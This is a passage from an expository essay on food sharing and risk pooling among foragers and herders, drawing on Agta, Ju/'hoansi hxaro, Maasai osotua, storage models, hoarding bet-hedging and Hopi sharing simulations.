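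Smith and colleagues conclude that the Agta rely on reciprocity where camps are stable and on demand sharing where they are not. The evidence for demand sharing is weaker. Players in the Taking Game had to take to get anything, and choosing the person with two tokens could have seemed fair. People who gave generously also tended to take little, so those in unstable camps may just have been less generous. Smith and colleagues accept that a lack of reciprocity does not prove that people share on demand.

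Agta camps near town were more stable, probably because schools, clinics, churches and paid work encouraged people to stay. These may also have affected how much people shared. Smith and colleagues considered whether contact with markets, rather than camp stability, had taught people to share more, but involvement in paid work did not predict behaviour in either game. Other influences of the town are still hard to rule out, because there were only 11 camps and the correlation between stability and distance from town was −0.77.

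They see the same contrast among the Ache, who shared meat throughout the band on forest treks but favoured reciprocal partners after settling on a reservation. Stable residence could explain this, but so could privacy. Nobody could have hidden meat in a trek camp, but houses in the settlement were widely spaced, so a family had more control over who knew what food it had to share.

### How much each explanation accounts for

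Jaeggi and Gurven's meta-analysis statistically combined the results of many studies to compare these explanations. People and other primates gave more food to those who gave to them, and this effect was about as large as those of kinship and tolerated scrounging (their term for tolerated theft). In human populations, the link between giving and receiving was statistically significant but weak. Short records would tend to make it look weaker than it is, while neighbours taking food from each other would make it look stronger.

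No single explanation accounts for most sharing everywhere, but one may dominate in a particular place. In the three reciprocal Agta camps, which two households were involved accounted for 80 to 96% of the variation in who shared with whom, after allowing for kinship. In the other three camps it accounted for 28 to 39%, and the rest of the variation came from some households giving or receiving more in general. On Mer, reciprocity explains almost none of the turtle sharing, and the size of the harvest matters more than the risk of failure.

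Nobody has a comparable figure for display. Its rewards are marriages, allies and good standing, which do not appear in a record of food. One-way gifts are consistent with display, but also with pressure, kinship and the Meriam rule against expecting repayment.

These effects overlap, so we could not divide all sharing into four separate portions even with perfect records. A woman may give meat to a cousin who lives next door, who fed her last week and who is now asking for some.

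## Partners and kin in other camps

None of these reasons for giving helps much when a shock leaves everyone in the camp hungry, including relatives. Either food has to come from a camp that is doing better, or the hungry have to go there.

How often a partner in another camp can help depends on how often the two camps fail together. Suppose that each camp has a bad year with probability *p*, and that the correlation between the camps' bad years is *r*. The chance that home fails in a given year while the partner's camp does not is

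*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*).

A partner in another camp can help when the home camp fails and the partner's camp does not. If each camp fails one year in ten, this happens in nine years out of a hundred when the camps fail independently, in four or five when the correlation between their failures is 0.5, and never when they always fail together. With independent camps, one partner can therefore help in 90% of the bad years at home. A second partner in a third independent camp raises this to 99%, but a second partner in the same camp as the first adds very little.

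### Hxaro among the Ju/'hoansi

The best-known ties of this kind are those of the Ju/'hoansi, about 2,000 people in north-western Botswana and north-eastern Namibia who lived mainly by foraging until the 1970s. Each band had a territory that could support it in an average year, but rain, water and wild food varied greatly between places and years. The Ju/'hoansi coped through hxaro, a system of gift exchange that the anthropologist Polly Wiessner studied from 1973 to 1975. As Wiessner explains in *Connecting the connected*, two partners gave each other gifts, often after long delays and in rough balance. The relationship committed each partner to support the other in times of need, and the gifts showed that it still held.

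The gifts were things like beads, arrows and clothing rather than food. Wiessner asked 59 adults to list their partners, then went through their possessions to find out where each item had come from. They had received 69% of their belongings from listed partners and had made another 27% themselves. They named 955 partnerships, an average of 16 each, but one person had only 2 and another had 42.

Wiessner and Huang (2022) report in *A 44-y perspective on the influence of cash on Ju/'hoansi Bushman networks* that partners lived between 2 and 200 km away. People at /Kae/kae, in Botswana, had about 70% of their partners across the border in Namibia. People formed partnerships mainly with blood relatives and could not marry close kin, so husbands and wives very rarely had partners in common. This meant a couple could call on about 30 people between them.

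People had formed 46% of their partnerships with close kin such as parents, siblings and first cousins, and 9% with friends or in-laws. They had inherited the other 45%. Ageing parents passed some of their partners on to their children, and when a parent died, the children gave the parent's possessions to the surviving partners and asked them to continue the relationship. Several children could inherit the same partner. After a few generations the two families might be only distantly related, but their history of helping each other held the partnership together.

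The number of partners changed with the family's needs. Young adults starting to have children had 13 on average. The average rose to 24 when their first children approached marriageable age, because partners helped find spouses, and fell to 12 in old age.

Not everyone was equally well insured. Of 16 people whose parents had unusually wide circles of partners, only seven had circles as wide as their parents'. The Ju/'hoansi told Wiessner that success in hxaro required social skill, the ability to produce and a reputation for generosity, which not all children had. Similarly, *Wealth Transmission and Inequality among Hunter-Gatherers*, by Smith, Hill and colleagues, found more broadly that children inherit their parents' advantages, including exchange partners, only to a low or moderate degree.

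### Travelling to the food

When food ran short, a Ju/'hoansi family usually went to live in a partner's camp for as long as it needed to, rather than waiting for the partner to send food. In censuses from 1967–68 and 1973–74, 93% of extended visits were to hxaro partners. Wiessner calculated that people spent an average of 3.3 months a year in partners' camps, while Wiessner and Huang give 4.4 months.

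Moving people has practical advantages over moving food. Meat spoils, and a family can walk across the Kalahari but cannot carry several months' supply of roots and nuts. Wiessner and Huang explain that visitors also hunted and gathered, adding to the host camp's food supply. The hosts mainly gave them access to land and water, which is a small sacrifice while wild food is plentiful.

The burden on a host camp rises with the number of guests. If a camp of 24 people moves in with another camp of 24, twice as many people live off the same land. If the visitors instead split into four families of six and each family joins a different camp of 24, each host camp grows by only a quarter. According to Wiessner and Huang, few Ju/'hoan villages could support a large party for long, so families dispersed, each following the husband's or the wife's connections. Having many partners in different places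 was therefore useful even though a family could visit only one at a time. Dispersing this way also helps to keep a population spread over several places, which the spreading gain requires.

The visiting records are good evidence that people used their partners' camps, but weaker evidence that they went because of hunger. Some Ju/'hoansi described spending one or two years travelling among partners to find spouses for their children. A count of visits doesn't distinguish those trips from the trips families made when their harvest of wild food failed, so the three or four months a year spent visiting don't show how often people needed help.

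By 1997 the Ju/'hoansi had half as many partners as in 1974, and by 2018 few people knew about hxaro except from stories. The share of gifts that came from distant relatives or unrelated people fell from 23% in 1974 to 1% in 2018. Wiessner and Huang connect the decline to permanent settlement. Villagers soon use up the wild food within reach, so a guest can no longer contribute much. Hosts then have to buy food for visitors with money they could have spent on clothes, school uniforms or debts. A border fence also made some visits harder, and pensions and food aid gave people another source of help, so settlement and cash may not explain the whole decline.

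The Basarwa (Bushmen) of northern Botswana had more local sharing arrangements. Elizabeth Cashdan identified reciprocal food sharing as one of the main ways they reduced risk (1985, cited in Giroux, McCord and colleagues, 2020, *Environmental heterogeneity and commodity sharing in smallholder agroecosystems*). She worked in two river regions between 1975 and 1977, when the people there had already settled and ate mostly cultivated food. Along the Nata River, she found very local sharing networks, which helped with local risks but not regional ones. She argued that as people settle, they rely less on reciprocity and use stored food to deal with region-wide shortages.

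Along the Botletle River, where habitats were more varied, Cashdan found ethnic groups that specialised in different products and traded them at standard prices. Trade takes advantage of lasting differences between places, such as fish in one and grain in another, but insurance requires places to have their bad years at different times. Two communities can therefore benefit from trading every year and still be unable to help each other in a drought that affects both.

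### Osotua among Maasai herders

The most detailed models of insurance between distant households concern the Maasai and other Maa-speaking herders of Kenya and Tanzania. The herders' main wealth is cattle, which can multiply between disasters and can be walked to a new owner, so the results do not apply directly to foragers who share meat and roots.

Campennì, Cronk and Aktipis (2021), in *Need-Based Transfers Enhance Resilience to Shocks*, describe partnerships that the Maasai call osotua, their word for umbilical cord. Many grow out of childhood friendships in which children share food and exchange small gifts. A herder may ask an osotua partner for animals only if he needs them, and only for as many as he needs. The partner should give them if he can without endangering his own family. Neither side keeps an account of these need-based transfers or expects them to balance, even in the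 long run. According to *Common knowledge promotes risk pooling in an experimental economic game*, the Maasai consider it inappropriate even to use the verb "to pay" about these gifts.

The Maasai also have loans, called esile, in which the borrower must return an animal at least as valuable as the one he received. If he dies before repaying, his heirs owe the debt. A lender may forgive someone who fails to repay, but afterwards calls him Pasile, "one whose debt I have forgiven", which is a mild public rebuke.

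### Simulated herds

In *Cooperation in an Uncertain World*, Aktipis, de Aguiar and colleagues (2016) used a computer simulation to compare the two rules. Each of the two simulated households has about six people and starts with 70 animals. Herds grow by 3.4% a year on average, up to a limit of 600, but drought or disease sometimes kills part of a herd. A household needs at least 64 animals. If it stays below that number for two years running, it drops out of the simulation, whereas a real family might turn to farming or foraging.

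Aktipis and colleagues give the average likelihood of a loss as 30% a year and its average severity as 10% of the herd. These figures are probably swapped. In *Node Survival in Networks under Correlated Attacks* (Hao, Armbruster and Hütt, 2015), which builds on the same simulation, about one household in ten loses some 30% of its herd each year. With those numbers, a herd's expected size rises by about 0.3% a year, but its long-run growth rate is slightly negative because losses compound. A household alone is therefore likely to fail eventually.

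A herd of 73 that loses 30% falls to 51. At ordinary growth it would take almost seven years to get back to 64, and the household has only two. A partner with at least 77 animals can supply all 13 that the household needs, but one who has just suffered the same loss can supply none.

Under the need-based rule, a household asks for help when it falls below 64 and gives what it can spare above 64. Under the debt-keeping rule, a household lends only to a partner who has repaid earlier loans, and stops lending to one who has taken more than five years to repay. The need-based pairs survived longest, then the debt-keeping pairs, then households that made no transfers.

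| Rule | Correlation between the two partners' survival times | Inequality of wealth (Gini coefficient) |
|---|---|---|
| No transfers | −0.01 | 0.576 |
| Debt-keeping | 0.40 | 0.516 |
| Need-based transfers | 0.54 | 0.418 |

Partners who help each other tend to last for similar lengths of time, and both tend to last longer than they would alone. These correlations show that transfers make the partners' fates depend on each other, as sharing does inside a camp.

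Debt-keeping does worse because debts are hardest to repay when help is most useful. A borrower who has just returned to 64 animals gains about two a year. He would need five or six years to repay 13 animals without falling below the minimum again, and has a 41% chance of another loss within the first five. If that happens, his partner will refuse to help again. Giving borrowers more time makes little difference in the later simulations by Campennì and colleagues, probably because a borrower still cannot get a second loan until he repays the first.

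The comparison somewhat misrepresents how the Maasai use debts. People usually ask for esile because they want to sell an animal for cash or need a particular kind of animal for a ceremony, not because they are about to lose their livelihood. The simulation shows that strict debt-keeping is poor insurance against disaster, but the Maasai already have osotua for that purpose.

The results also depended on the size and frequency of losses. The choice of rule made no difference when losses were so small or rare that every household survived, or so large or frequent that every household failed. The need-based rule had its greatest advantage over debt-keeping when a loss killed 20–30% of the herd, or when losses came in 5–10% of years. Neither rule consistently did better than no exchange unless households gave at least 80% of the time when they were asked and able to give.

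### Shared shocks and hidden wealth

Campennì and colleagues extended the comparison to networks of 30 to 100 households over 100 years. They varied the probability that a loss would hit every household at once, from 0 to 1, and ran each combination of settings 10,000 times. Households survived at higher rates when shocks were less correlated and when networks were larger. When shocks were uncorrelated, the need-based rule did better than debt-keeping in every type of network.

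In networks where a few households had very many partners, however, the more generous rule soon lost its advantage as more losses affected everybody, because it can't do much if nobody has animals to give. When one loss in ten affected everybody, the advantage remained only in networks of fewer than 60 households, and when one in five did, only in networks of fewer than 40.

The simulations by Hao and colleagues show more clearly why distance matters. They placed 100 households in a ring, each with about four partners. In one version most partners were near neighbours, and in the other 80% of the ties were redirected at random around the ring. Having any network raised survival by more than half. Distant ties helped most, compared with local ones, when disasters hit neighbouring households in the same few years, as a local drought would. When disasters struck households all around the ring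 at about the same time, survival was lower and the shape of the network made little difference.

One of their findings seems to contradict this, because survival was highest when disasters were concentrated in particular places. Hao and colleagues kept the total number of disasters constant, so more disasters in one place meant fewer elsewhere. Later disasters often hit places where the herds had already died out. This helps the average household but not those in the places hit most often, and it does not mean that a shock does less harm when it also hits the neighbours.

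The Maasai have experienced a shock too widespread for their partnerships to handle. Over 19 years in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, drought and epidemics struck people and livestock across a large area. The Maasai call this period Emutai, roughly "the wiping out". Campennì and colleagues report that social relations broke down and that sections of the Maasai fought a civil war. In such a disaster, even a herder with partners in several districts may find that none can help.

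Partners may also fail to help because they hide what they have. Under a need-based rule, a household can cheat by asking when it isn't in need or by claiming to have nothing to spare. Large herds are hard to conceal, but a Maasai herder could leave some of his animals in a friend's herd. Aktipis and colleagues checked this possibility with livestock censuses. The number of animals in a herder's herd correlated with the number he owned at 0.98 among 183 Mukogodo Maasai herders in Kenya and 0.97 among 44 Karimojong herders in Uganda, so herd size was a good guide to a man's wealth.

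People can hide food in a house or money in a bank. Three experiments with people, reported in *Need-based transfer systems are more vulnerable to cheating when resources are hidden*, support the conclusion in the title. Wiessner and Huang found something similar among Ju/'hoansi with good salaries, who often had large debts at the local shops and so could say that they had nothing left to share.

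### What insurance between camps requires

A partner's camp must tend to do well when one's own does badly, or at least not fail in the same years. Having more partners does not help if their camps all fail together. *Helping each other to avoid and recover from disaster*, from ASU News, lists Aktipis and Cronk's principles for successful risk pooling, one of which is that the system must be large enough to cover the scale of the risk. A network of neighbouring camps may be large enough to cover a failed waterhole, but even a network across much of Maasai country was too small for the Emutai disaster.

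Help must also arrive in time. If a family with children walks 20 km a day, a partner 200 km away is ten days' journey, perhaps along a route with little water. That partner cannot help with a single day without meat, but could save the family in a bad season if they set out while they are still strong enough to walk. The partners whose luck depends least on the family's own are often the hardest to reach and to observe, so it is difficult to tell whether they really have nothing to give. This may be one reason why the Ju/'hoansi kept gifts moving between visits.

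No court enforced hxaro or osotua. The Ju/'hoansi relied instead on reputation, the history between two families and the wish to keep a partnership for their children. One of them explained that people kept up unproductive ties "because useless people often have good children". The Maasai regard osotua as unbreakable and expect a partner to look after his herd responsibly, which discourages him from taking foolish risks and leaving others to cover his losses. Every Ju/'hoan adult also inherited a claim to use the territories of both parents, which did not depend on a partner's generosity.

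Finally, the ties must be worth maintaining in years when nobody needs help. If two independent camps each fail once in a hundred years, each will need the other and find it able to help only about once a century. Few people would maintain a partnership for that alone. The Ju/'hoansi spent months of each year visiting, and most of their possessions were gifts, but they also got spouses, company, news and goods such as metal and pots through the same partners. These benefits could keep a network going until a disaster, when people would need it.

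### Do people choose partners with independent luck?

These benefits make it hard to tell why people keep partners in other camps. If they mainly wanted insurance, they would choose partners whose food supply varies independently of their own. But they might also end up with distant partners if kinship or trade mattered more, because relatives marry into other camps and traders look for goods they lack at home.

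Some of the evidence favours the insurance explanation. Ju/'hoan partners differed in age, sex, ability and where they lived, and Wiessner and Huang conclude that conditions across the region varied enough for pooling to work. People also had more relatives than they could maintain partnerships with, and used hxaro to mark the ones they accepted responsibility for, so kinship limited their choice of partners but did not fully determine it. Campennì and colleagues write that the Maasai often seek partners in other ecological zones so that their risks complement each other. The highlands get more rain than the lowlands but have more disease.

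But distance is only a rough guide to how closely camps' food supplies are correlated. Two camps 150 km apart may depend on the same rains, while two camps 20 km apart may have waterholes that fail in different years. Wiessner recorded each hxaro partner's kinship, personal attributes and place of residence. These records can show that partners were spread out, but not that their food supplies varied independently. The statement about Maasai ecological zones describes what people try to do, not how often they succeed. In the osotua simulations, the researchers chose the networks themselves, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they had no ethnological evidence for theirs.

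Giroux and colleagues come closer to a test, although they studied settled farmers. They surveyed 315 households on the slopes of Mount Kenya, where annual rainfall drops from about 1,400 mm in the highest areas to less than 450 mm in the lowest. In the previous year, 57% of households had given or received crops, livestock or other goods as support. Poorer households in drier places were more likely to receive more than they gave, and households gave most after the harvest, when their stores were fullest.

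Goods therefore went where they were needed, but lasting differences between wet and dry places would produce the same pattern. If the transfers were insurance, the flow would reverse in years when the wetter places did badly, and a one-year survey can't show that. Support also came from government and charities, so some of what the dry households received was not from partners.

A better test would compare the partners people chose with equally close relatives they passed over, using records of rainfall, water and game at each place over many years. If people choose partners for insurance, the partners' bad years should coincide with bad years at home less often than the other relatives' bad years do.

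## Storing food, and why it competes with sharing

When a drought hits everyone a family knows, no partner has food to spare, but food saved from an earlier year is still there. How much food people should save depends on how fast it spoils and how often bad years come in a row.

### How much to store

In the earlier example, everyone in a region gets 9 units of food in a good year and 1 in a bad year, and each person's expected number of offspring is the square root of the food they eat. Suppose that good and bad years alternate, and that a fifth of any stored food spoils before the next year. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that people breed once a year, and that deaths affect every type equally and keep the population constant, so a store feeds as many people as filled it.

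Someone who stores *s* units in a good year eats 9 − *s* that year and 1 + 0.8*s* in the bad year that follows. The growth factor is the geometric mean of the two square roots:

[(9 − *s*)(1 + 0.8*s*)]^(1/4).

This is largest when *s* is 3.875. The person then eats about 5.1 units in good years and 4.1 in bad ones. The growth factor is 2.14, compared with 1.73 without storage. If nothing spoiled, the best plan would be to store 4 units and eat 5 every year, which would give a growth factor of 2.24.

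Storage is worthwhile even when a lot of the food spoils. If half of the stored food spoils, the best amount to store is 3.5 units and the growth factor is still 1.97. An extra unit adds nine times as much to the long-run growth rate when people have 1 unit as when they have 9, so storing some food is better than storing none as long as more than a ninth of it survives.

### Runs of bad years

In reality, bad years can follow one another instead of alternating with good ones. If each year is equally likely to be good or bad, regardless of the year before, half of all bad years are followed by another. A store of 3.9 units is enough for only one bad year. To eat 4.1 units a year through two consecutive bad years, a person has to start with 8.7 units in store, and through three, 14.8, because food kept for longer loses another fifth each year. Nobody can save that much from a single harvest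 of 9 units and still eat enough that year.

When each year is good or bad independently of the one before, the best plan is to build up a larger store over a run of good years. A numerical solution gives a store of about 3.7 units after the first good year, 5.8 after the second, and up to about 8.6 after a long run. In a bad year people eat only part of the store, in case the next year is bad too. The store at the end of a good year averages about 5.5 units, compared with 3.9 when good and bad years alternate.

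Even this plan gives a growth factor of only about 1.94, and people still have to live on 1 unit roughly one year in ten. Someone who never stored more than 3.9 units, and used it all up in the first bad year, would have a growth factor of 1.90 and have to live on 1 unit one year in four. Two regions that have independent harvests and exchange food reach 1.97 without storing anything.

Stored food can be lost in other ways besides spoilage. *Fox Squirrels Match Food Assessment and Cache Effort to Value and Scarcity* points out that a squirrel may forget where it put its food, or another animal may steal it. People remember better, but they have to guard or hide their stores, and a large store is hard to carry. Page and colleagues link storage to more permanent settlement for this reason. A family that stays with its store is less free to move in with a partner when the local harvest fails.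 Page and colleagues add that after households adopt one way of handling risk, they seem to become increasingly locked into it.

### What a store does to obligations

A household with reserves needs its neighbours less. In the example, someone with no stored food has 1 unit in a bad year, and a gift of one unit adds 0.41 expected offspring. Someone who stored 3.9 units the year before has 4.1 units in the bad year, and the same gift adds only 0.23.

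Someone living on 4.1 units in a bad year also loses more by giving food away. Giving up one unit lowers their expected offspring by 0.26, compared with 0.17 for a forager who has just brought in 9 units. Even if the unit were certain to be returned in a later bad year, getting it back would not make up for the loss if the giver had 4.1 units then too. The exchange is worthwhile only if the giver might be worse off when the unit is returned, for instance in a second bad year running or after a theft.

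Requests for food can also discourage people from storing it. Suppose one person in a group of five stores food and has to divide it equally with four others who stored nothing. After spoilage, he gets back only 0.16 of each unit he stored, and the best amount for him to store falls from 3.9 units to 1.4. In a group of eight he gets back a tenth of each unit, which is below the one-ninth threshold, so he should store nothing. All eight would do better if they each stored 3.9 units, but none gains by being the only one to store.

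Page and colleagues describe a similar problem in real communities. Wealthier people may face more and more requests while rarely needing help themselves, and some withdraw from their networks, although studies don't find this everywhere. Hadley found that among the Pimbwe, who farm in Tanzania, wealthier women with many relatives faced excessive demands, and that their children were less well nourished as a result.

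### Daily sharing in 73 societies

If stores make people less dependent on their neighbours, societies that store food should be less likely to share it every day. Ringen, Duda and Jaeggi (2019), in *The evolution of daily food sharing*, tested this with 73 non-industrial societies from around the world. The ethnographic descriptions date from 1634 to 1965, with a median of 1935. For each society, coders had judged whether a typical household gave food to other households daily or almost daily without being forced to. They judged that it did in 19 of the 73.

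Related societies may share food because they inherited the same custom, so they can't be counted as independent pieces of evidence. Ringen and colleagues accounted for this with a family tree of human populations, built from genetic and linguistic data. Their statistical model allowed for more similarity between societies that were more closely related or were described at around the same time. They used it to estimate how the probability of daily sharing varied with storage, hunting, livestock, trade and other features.

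Storage had an estimated effect of −1.06 on daily food sharing (Cohen's *d*, where 0.8 conventionally counts as large), with a 98% probability under the model that the effect was negative. An egalitarian society with no storage, food trade or daily labour sharing, and average values for the other features, had a 50% chance of sharing food daily. Converting the effect back into a probability suggests that storage alone would lower this chance to about 13%. Storage, external trade and social stratification together lowered it to 2%.

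Livestock had about the same effect as storage (−1.08), which makes sense because a herd is also a store of food. Daily sharing of labour was associated with daily sharing of food (1.14). The family tree accounted for little of the variation once the model included the other features, which suggests that sharing customs change fairly quickly with local conditions.

Two results fit the insurance explanation less well. First, hunting is a risky way to get food, yet societies that hunted more were no more likely to share daily once the model accounted for storage, livestock and the other variables. Hunting did predict sharing on its own, but few societies both hunt a lot and have stores or livestock, so it may not be possible to separate the effects with these data. Second, sharing was more common where the climate and plant growth were more predictable. Ringen and colleagues suspect that these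 were poor measures of how predictable food was. In hunting records from 40 societies, the measures did not consistently predict hunting success.

The storage result also does not show that stores cause people to stop sharing, because the study observes each society at only one time and so cannot show which came first. Ringen and colleagues also recorded storage only as present or absent, which groups household larders with communal granaries. The two should affect sharing differently, since a communal granary is itself a way of pooling food.

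The study also covers only daily sharing. Ember and colleagues (2018), who compiled the sharing data, found that customs of giving to other households were nearly universal and were linked to occasional disasters that destroy food, whereas daily sharing was not linked to such disasters. This fits the idea that people share every day to cope with daily luck and keep wider obligations for emergencies, so a society that stops sharing daily once it has granaries may still keep those wider obligations.

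### Agta camps that settle

Changes within one population would be better evidence than differences between societies. Page and colleagues compared settled Agta camps with ones that still moved. They expected mothers in mobile camps to pool risk by exchanging childcare with many households, including those of distant relatives and unrelated people. In settled camps, where households had more possessions, they expected mothers to rely on a smaller circle of fathers, older children and grandparents.

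The researchers followed 78 children under six for nine hours each, noting every 20 seconds who came within three metres and looked after them. Sixty lived in seven settled camps and 18 in three mobile ones. The predictions mostly failed. Mothers in settled camps had more helpers with light care, such as watching or talking to a child, with an average of 25.4 compared with 18.8. The averages for more demanding care, such as feeding and carrying, were 10.2 and 9.1, which was not a significant difference. Distant relatives and unrelated people helped about as much in both kinds of camp.

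As predicted, grandmothers provided demanding care more often in settled camps, with an estimated 36 instances per grandmother compared with 9 in mobile camps. But grandmothers in settled camps had fewer young children of their own (1.0 on average, compared with 2.3), so they had more time to help regardless of how the household managed risk. Contrary to the prediction, brothers provided less of the light care in settled camps.

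This is a weak test of whether stores replace sharing. Households in the two kinds of camp did not differ significantly in how much rice they kept, and none had more than 14 kg. That is about 50,000 kcal, or around five days' food for a family of five. It would not get a family through a long illness or a failed season, so settled families may have needed their neighbours as much as mobile ones did. Page and colleagues also suggest that infectious disease, which was more common in settled camps, could give mothers a reason to keep many helpers.

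Childcare may also be the wrong thing to measure. Page and colleagues cite a study of the Tsimane, who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon, in which people repaid childcare with childcare, but food sharing did not follow this pattern. Two mothers who take turns minding each other's children gain time to forage, which is useful even if neither ever has a bad year. Settled mothers could keep up these arrangements while sharing less food.

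### Money and markets

Money works like a store of food that doesn't rot, as long as someone has food to sell. People can also use it to buy food from places with better harvests. In Ringen and colleagues' study, societies that got a substantial part of their food through external trade were less likely to share daily (−0.68, with a 90% probability that the effect was negative). This evidence is weaker than the evidence for storage, which was also associated with less sharing.

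However, differences between societies do not show what happens when a household starts earning money. Ringen and colleagues cite a study of the Tsimane by Gurven, Jaeggi and others (2015) as evidence that markets need not displace reciprocal exchange. Wealthier Tsimane households gave away a larger proportion of their food and had more sharing partners. Households with more wealth or income relied no less on others for food. But villages with higher average incomes had less reciprocity.

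The household results don't fit a simple rule that people stop sharing when they can insure themselves. Richer households may have more to give and still value the goodwill, since neighbours can provide labour or care that may be hard to buy in a village. But the results come from an early stage of involvement with markets, and the Ju/'hoansi kept fewer hxaro partners once they had settled and begun to earn cash. Whether money displaces sharing probably depends on what else people get from their partners.

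### How much should a squirrel hoard?

Animals that live on their own hoards also have to decide how much to store, but they have no obligation to share. In *Storage for Good Times and Bad*, the economist Ted Bergstrom asks how rats and squirrels decide how much to hoard when they don't know how long the winter will be. He argues that natural selection is likely to produce random differences in attitudes to systemic risk (risk that affects the whole population at once), even among genetically identical individuals.

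An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose one winter in ten is long, and every squirrel in the region has the same winter. A squirrel with a small hoard averages 2 offspring after a short winter but starves in a long one. A squirrel with a large hoard survives either kind of winter, but predators kill more large hoarders while they gather the extra food, so they average only 1.5 offspring.

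Small hoards give more offspring on average, 1.8 compared with 1.5 for large hoards, but a type that always makes small hoards dies out in the first long winter. A type that always makes large hoards multiplies by 1.5 every year.

As in Zhang and colleagues' example of sunshine and rain, a type can do better than either if its members divide between the two options. If a fraction *h* make large hoards, the type multiplies by 2 − 0.5*h* after a short winter and by 1.5*h* after a long one. Its long-run growth rate is

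0.9 ln(2 − 0.5*h*) + 0.1 ln(1.5*h*),

which is highest when *h* is 0.4. The type then multiplies by 1.8 after short winters and 0.6 after long ones, for a long-run factor of 1.61. If gathering a large hoard were more dangerous and left only 1 offspring on average, the best fraction would fall to 0.2. With the original danger, if at least one winter in four were long, every squirrel should make a large hoard.

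The mixture has to come from a single inherited type, as with Heller and Nehama's bold and cautious people. A gene that gives each squirrel a 0.4 probability of being a large hoarder restores the mixture every year.

Haaland and colleagues call this diversified bet-hedging, which works by making the fortunes of individuals with the same genes less correlated. As bet-hedging usually does, it lowers the average number of offspring, from 1.8 per year with small hoards alone to 1.68 with the mixture. If all members of a type made large hoards, that would be conservative bet-hedging, in which every individual takes the safer option.

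Some real rodents differ in how much they hoard. *The Individual Division of Food Hoarding in Autumn Brandt's Voles* reports that some voles hoarded often and others rarely, but explains this as a division of labour within cooperative groups. According to *Boldness suppresses hoarding behavior in food hoarding season and reduces over‐wintering survival*, bolder Mongolian gerbils hoard less and are less likely to survive the winter, which suggests that personality plays a part. Neither explanation requires bet-hedging. To test Bergstrom's idea, biologists would need to find differences in hoarding between animals with the same genes, and show that light hoarders do better after short winters and heavy hoarders after long ones. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* warns that it is difficult to tell whether variation in a population comes from identical genes acting at random or from genetic differences.

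In *On the evolution of hoarding, risk-taking, and wealth distribution* (2014), Bergstrom uses the theory of hoarding to explore human attitudes to risk. If people evolved in the same way, identical twins could differ in how cautious they are about a drought or an epidemic without either being mistaken. But twins also have different experiences, so such a difference would not show that selection had caused it.

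Extending the squirrel example to people also leaves out sharing. In the example, 60% of the squirrels hoard too little for a long winter and starve, while the other 40% have enough. Hungry people would ask their neighbours for food, and the neighbours would have to decide whether their stores could feed everyone until spring.

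## When sharing leaves everyone short

Suppose five households each need 10 units of food to survive the winter, and they have 20, 10, 8, 4 and 3. If nobody shares, the first two survive. If they divide all the food equally, each gets 9 units and everyone starves. If the richest household keeps 10 units and gives away the rest, the number of survivors depends on whom it helps first.

| Food without sharing | After equal division | Surplus given to the largest shortfall first | Surplus given to the smallest shortfall first |
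|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| 4 | 9 | 7 | 10 |
| 3 | 9 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 survive | None survive | 3 survive | 4 survive |

The five households have 45 units of food between them, enough for four households at most, so no rule could save more than the one in the last column. Helping the hungriest household first saves one fewer, though it may seem kinder. With five more units, equal division would have saved all five households.

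### Why a minimum changes the result

Equal shares produce the most offspring when the fitness function is concave, but it isn't concave around a survival threshold. Winterhalder and colleagues describe a common simplification of the S-shaped curve, in which the value of food is 0 below a minimum and 1 above it. If two households need 10 units each and have 12 and 6, one survives without sharing, but neither survives on equal shares of 9. If they have 14 and 8, equal shares of 11 save both. Equal division therefore helps when the average is above the minimum and does harm when it is below.

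Pooling food can lower every household's chance of survival when the average harvest is less than each household needs. Suppose five households have independent harvests that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 units, and each needs 10 units to survive. If the average harvest is 12 units, a household that keeps its own food has a 69% chance of having enough, and one that pools with the other four has an 87% chance. If the average harvest is only 8 units, pooling lowers the chance from 31% to 13%.

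When the average harvest is 12 units, pooling makes each household safer but raises the chance that all five starve in the same year from 0.3% to 13%. A type whose members all lived in one such group could die out in a single winter.

Few real minimums are this sharp. A household with nine tenths of the food it needs would probably get thin and fall ill more often, but some of its members might live. If a household with 9 units had an 80% chance of surviving, equal division in the first example would save four households on average, about as many as the best rule. The case against equal division is strongest when a small shortfall is nearly always fatal.

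Some animals behave as if they needed to get a minimum amount of food. In an experiment by Caraco and colleagues (1990), which Winterhalder and colleagues summarise, yellow-eyed juncos chose between a fixed number of seeds and a variable number with the same average. At 19°C, when the birds were getting more energy than they used, 61% avoided the variable option and only one bird favoured it. At 1°C, when they were getting too little, 42% favoured it and only one significantly avoided it. But researchers have found it difficult to produce this switch in larger animals and those that eat many kinds of food, and Winterhalder and colleagues suspect that it is rare in humans.

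African herders may be an exception. Mace and Houston (1989) calculated which animals would give a household the best chance of surviving in the long run. Sheep and goats multiply quickly but die in droughts, while camels multiply slowly and withstand them. They found that a household with too few animals to live on should keep only sheep and goats, and a richer one should exchange some of them for camels. Mace (1990) found support for this in data from four herding peoples. However, a poor family might keep goats only because it can't afford a camel.

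### Hopi harvests

Hegmon (1989) used a computer simulation to compare sharing rules among the Hopi, Pueblo farmers in what is now Arizona. In the early twentieth century the Hopi planted corn in several places, because hail, floods or grasshoppers could ruin one field and spare another. Custom also obliged households to exchange food. *Hegmon's Model of Sharing* (Bergin 2013) describes simulated households that share nothing, pool everything within a group, or practise restricted sharing. Under restricted sharing, a household first meets its own needs and then pools what is left with its neighbours.

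Winterhalder and colleagues report that when households each plant 3.15 hectares of corn in three fields, 46% survive 20 years without sharing, 73% with full pooling and 92% with restricted sharing. If the risk were the same every year, a household would fail about once in 26 years on its own, once in 64 with full pooling and once in 240 with restricted sharing. For restricted sharing, Hegmon preferred groups of roughly five to seven households.

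Full pooling still did much better than no sharing, so the groups must usually have had enough food for everyone. It did worse than restricted sharing because in very bad years, households with only just enough food had to divide it with neighbours who had almost none.

In any single year, restricted sharing can save at least as many households as either of the other rules. When a group has enough food for everyone, its surpluses add up to at least as much as its shortfalls, so they can feed every household that is short. When the group has too little, the households that had enough still have enough. This works only if the surplus goes to households that need it. If the richest household in the first example divided its 10 spare units equally among all five, each would get 2 and only three would survive. Over several years the comparison is less simple, because a household that gives away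 its surplus cannot store it for the next bad harvest.

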